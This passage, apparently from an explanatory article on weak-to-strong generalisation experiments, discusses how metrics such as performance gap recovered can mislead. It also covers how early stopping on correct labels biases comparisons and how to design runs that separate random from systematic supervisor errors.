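All three supervisors have the same error. In the bottom row, the student recovers more than half the gap, but training the model on the 300 correct labels alone would have given little more than half the error. The paper's synthetic experiments show the same contrast. With an overlap of 90, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model, and with an overlap of 10 it could beat both. On the face photographs, both PGR and the outperforming ratio fell as the number of correct labels grew.

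The ratio can also mislead when models differ in size, because larger models may learn more from a few correct labels. Suppose a small model's error is 0.20 after direct training and 0.15 as a student, while a large model's error is 0.08 either way. The ratio falls from 1.33 to 1, although the large student makes about half as many mistakes as the small one. Both errors should therefore be reported with the ratio.

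### Tuning on correct labels

Choosing when to stop training can hide the difference between random and systematic errors. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and its student is 90% accurate early in training and 82% accurate at the end. Suppose also that if the supervisor's errors are systematic, the student makes mistakes only by copying them.

| Supervisor's errors | Agreement with weak labels, early | Agreement with weak labels, late |
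|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Systematic | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A researcher who stops training when agreement with the weak labels is highest would choose the early student in the first row and the late one in the second. One who stops on correct labels would choose the early student in both rows. Stopping on correct labels adds eight points only where the errors are systematic, and makes the two supervisors look equally good. If larger students copy more of the systematic errors, it also helps them more than smaller ones. The same applies to learning rates, loss functions and any other setting that a researcher chooses on correct labels.

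EleutherAI avoided this by dividing each dataset into four parts. It used correct labels to train the supervisor and score the final test, and the supervisor's predictions to train the student and decide when to stop training. This matches a situation where nobody can reliably label the student's task, but stopping based on the supervisor's predictions can select a student that has learned to imitate the supervisor's mistakes.

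A study may be unable to avoid using some correct labels. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' labels and the students' predictions are the same but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases. A study that tunes on correct labels should therefore use the same number of them at every model size and also give them to the directly trained model.

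### Separating error type, accuracy and size

A fair comparison varies the type of error, the supervisor's accuracy and the student's size independently. One way to do this starts from a small model's labels:

1. Let the small model label the training examples, and count its mistakes.
2. Make a second set of labels by moving those mistakes to random examples with the same correct answer. This keeps the accuracy and the balance between false positives and false negatives. If the labels are probabilities, move those as well.
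3. Make a third set by placing the same number of mistakes in one recognisable group, such as medical statements. Keep that group's share the same in the training and test data.
4. Repeat this with supervisors of other accuracies.
5. Train every student size on every set of labels, with the same examples and the same rule for stopping.

With three types of error, three accuracies, four student sizes and three random seeds, this takes 108 student runs. The ceiling and the directly trained model add 12 runs each. The results for one supervisor with an accuracy of 0.80 might look like this:

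| Student | Original mistakes | Mistakes moved at random | Cost of systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

A study that used only randomly flipped labels would find the larger student nine points ahead, while one that used only the small model's own labels would find it two points ahead. The last column explains the difference. The larger student averages out random mistakes better, but it also copies more of the systematic ones. Measuring how often each student repeats its supervisor's mistakes on new examples would test this explanation directly. Adding an equally accurate supervisor from another model family would help show how much of the copying comes from mistakes the student already shared with its supervisor.
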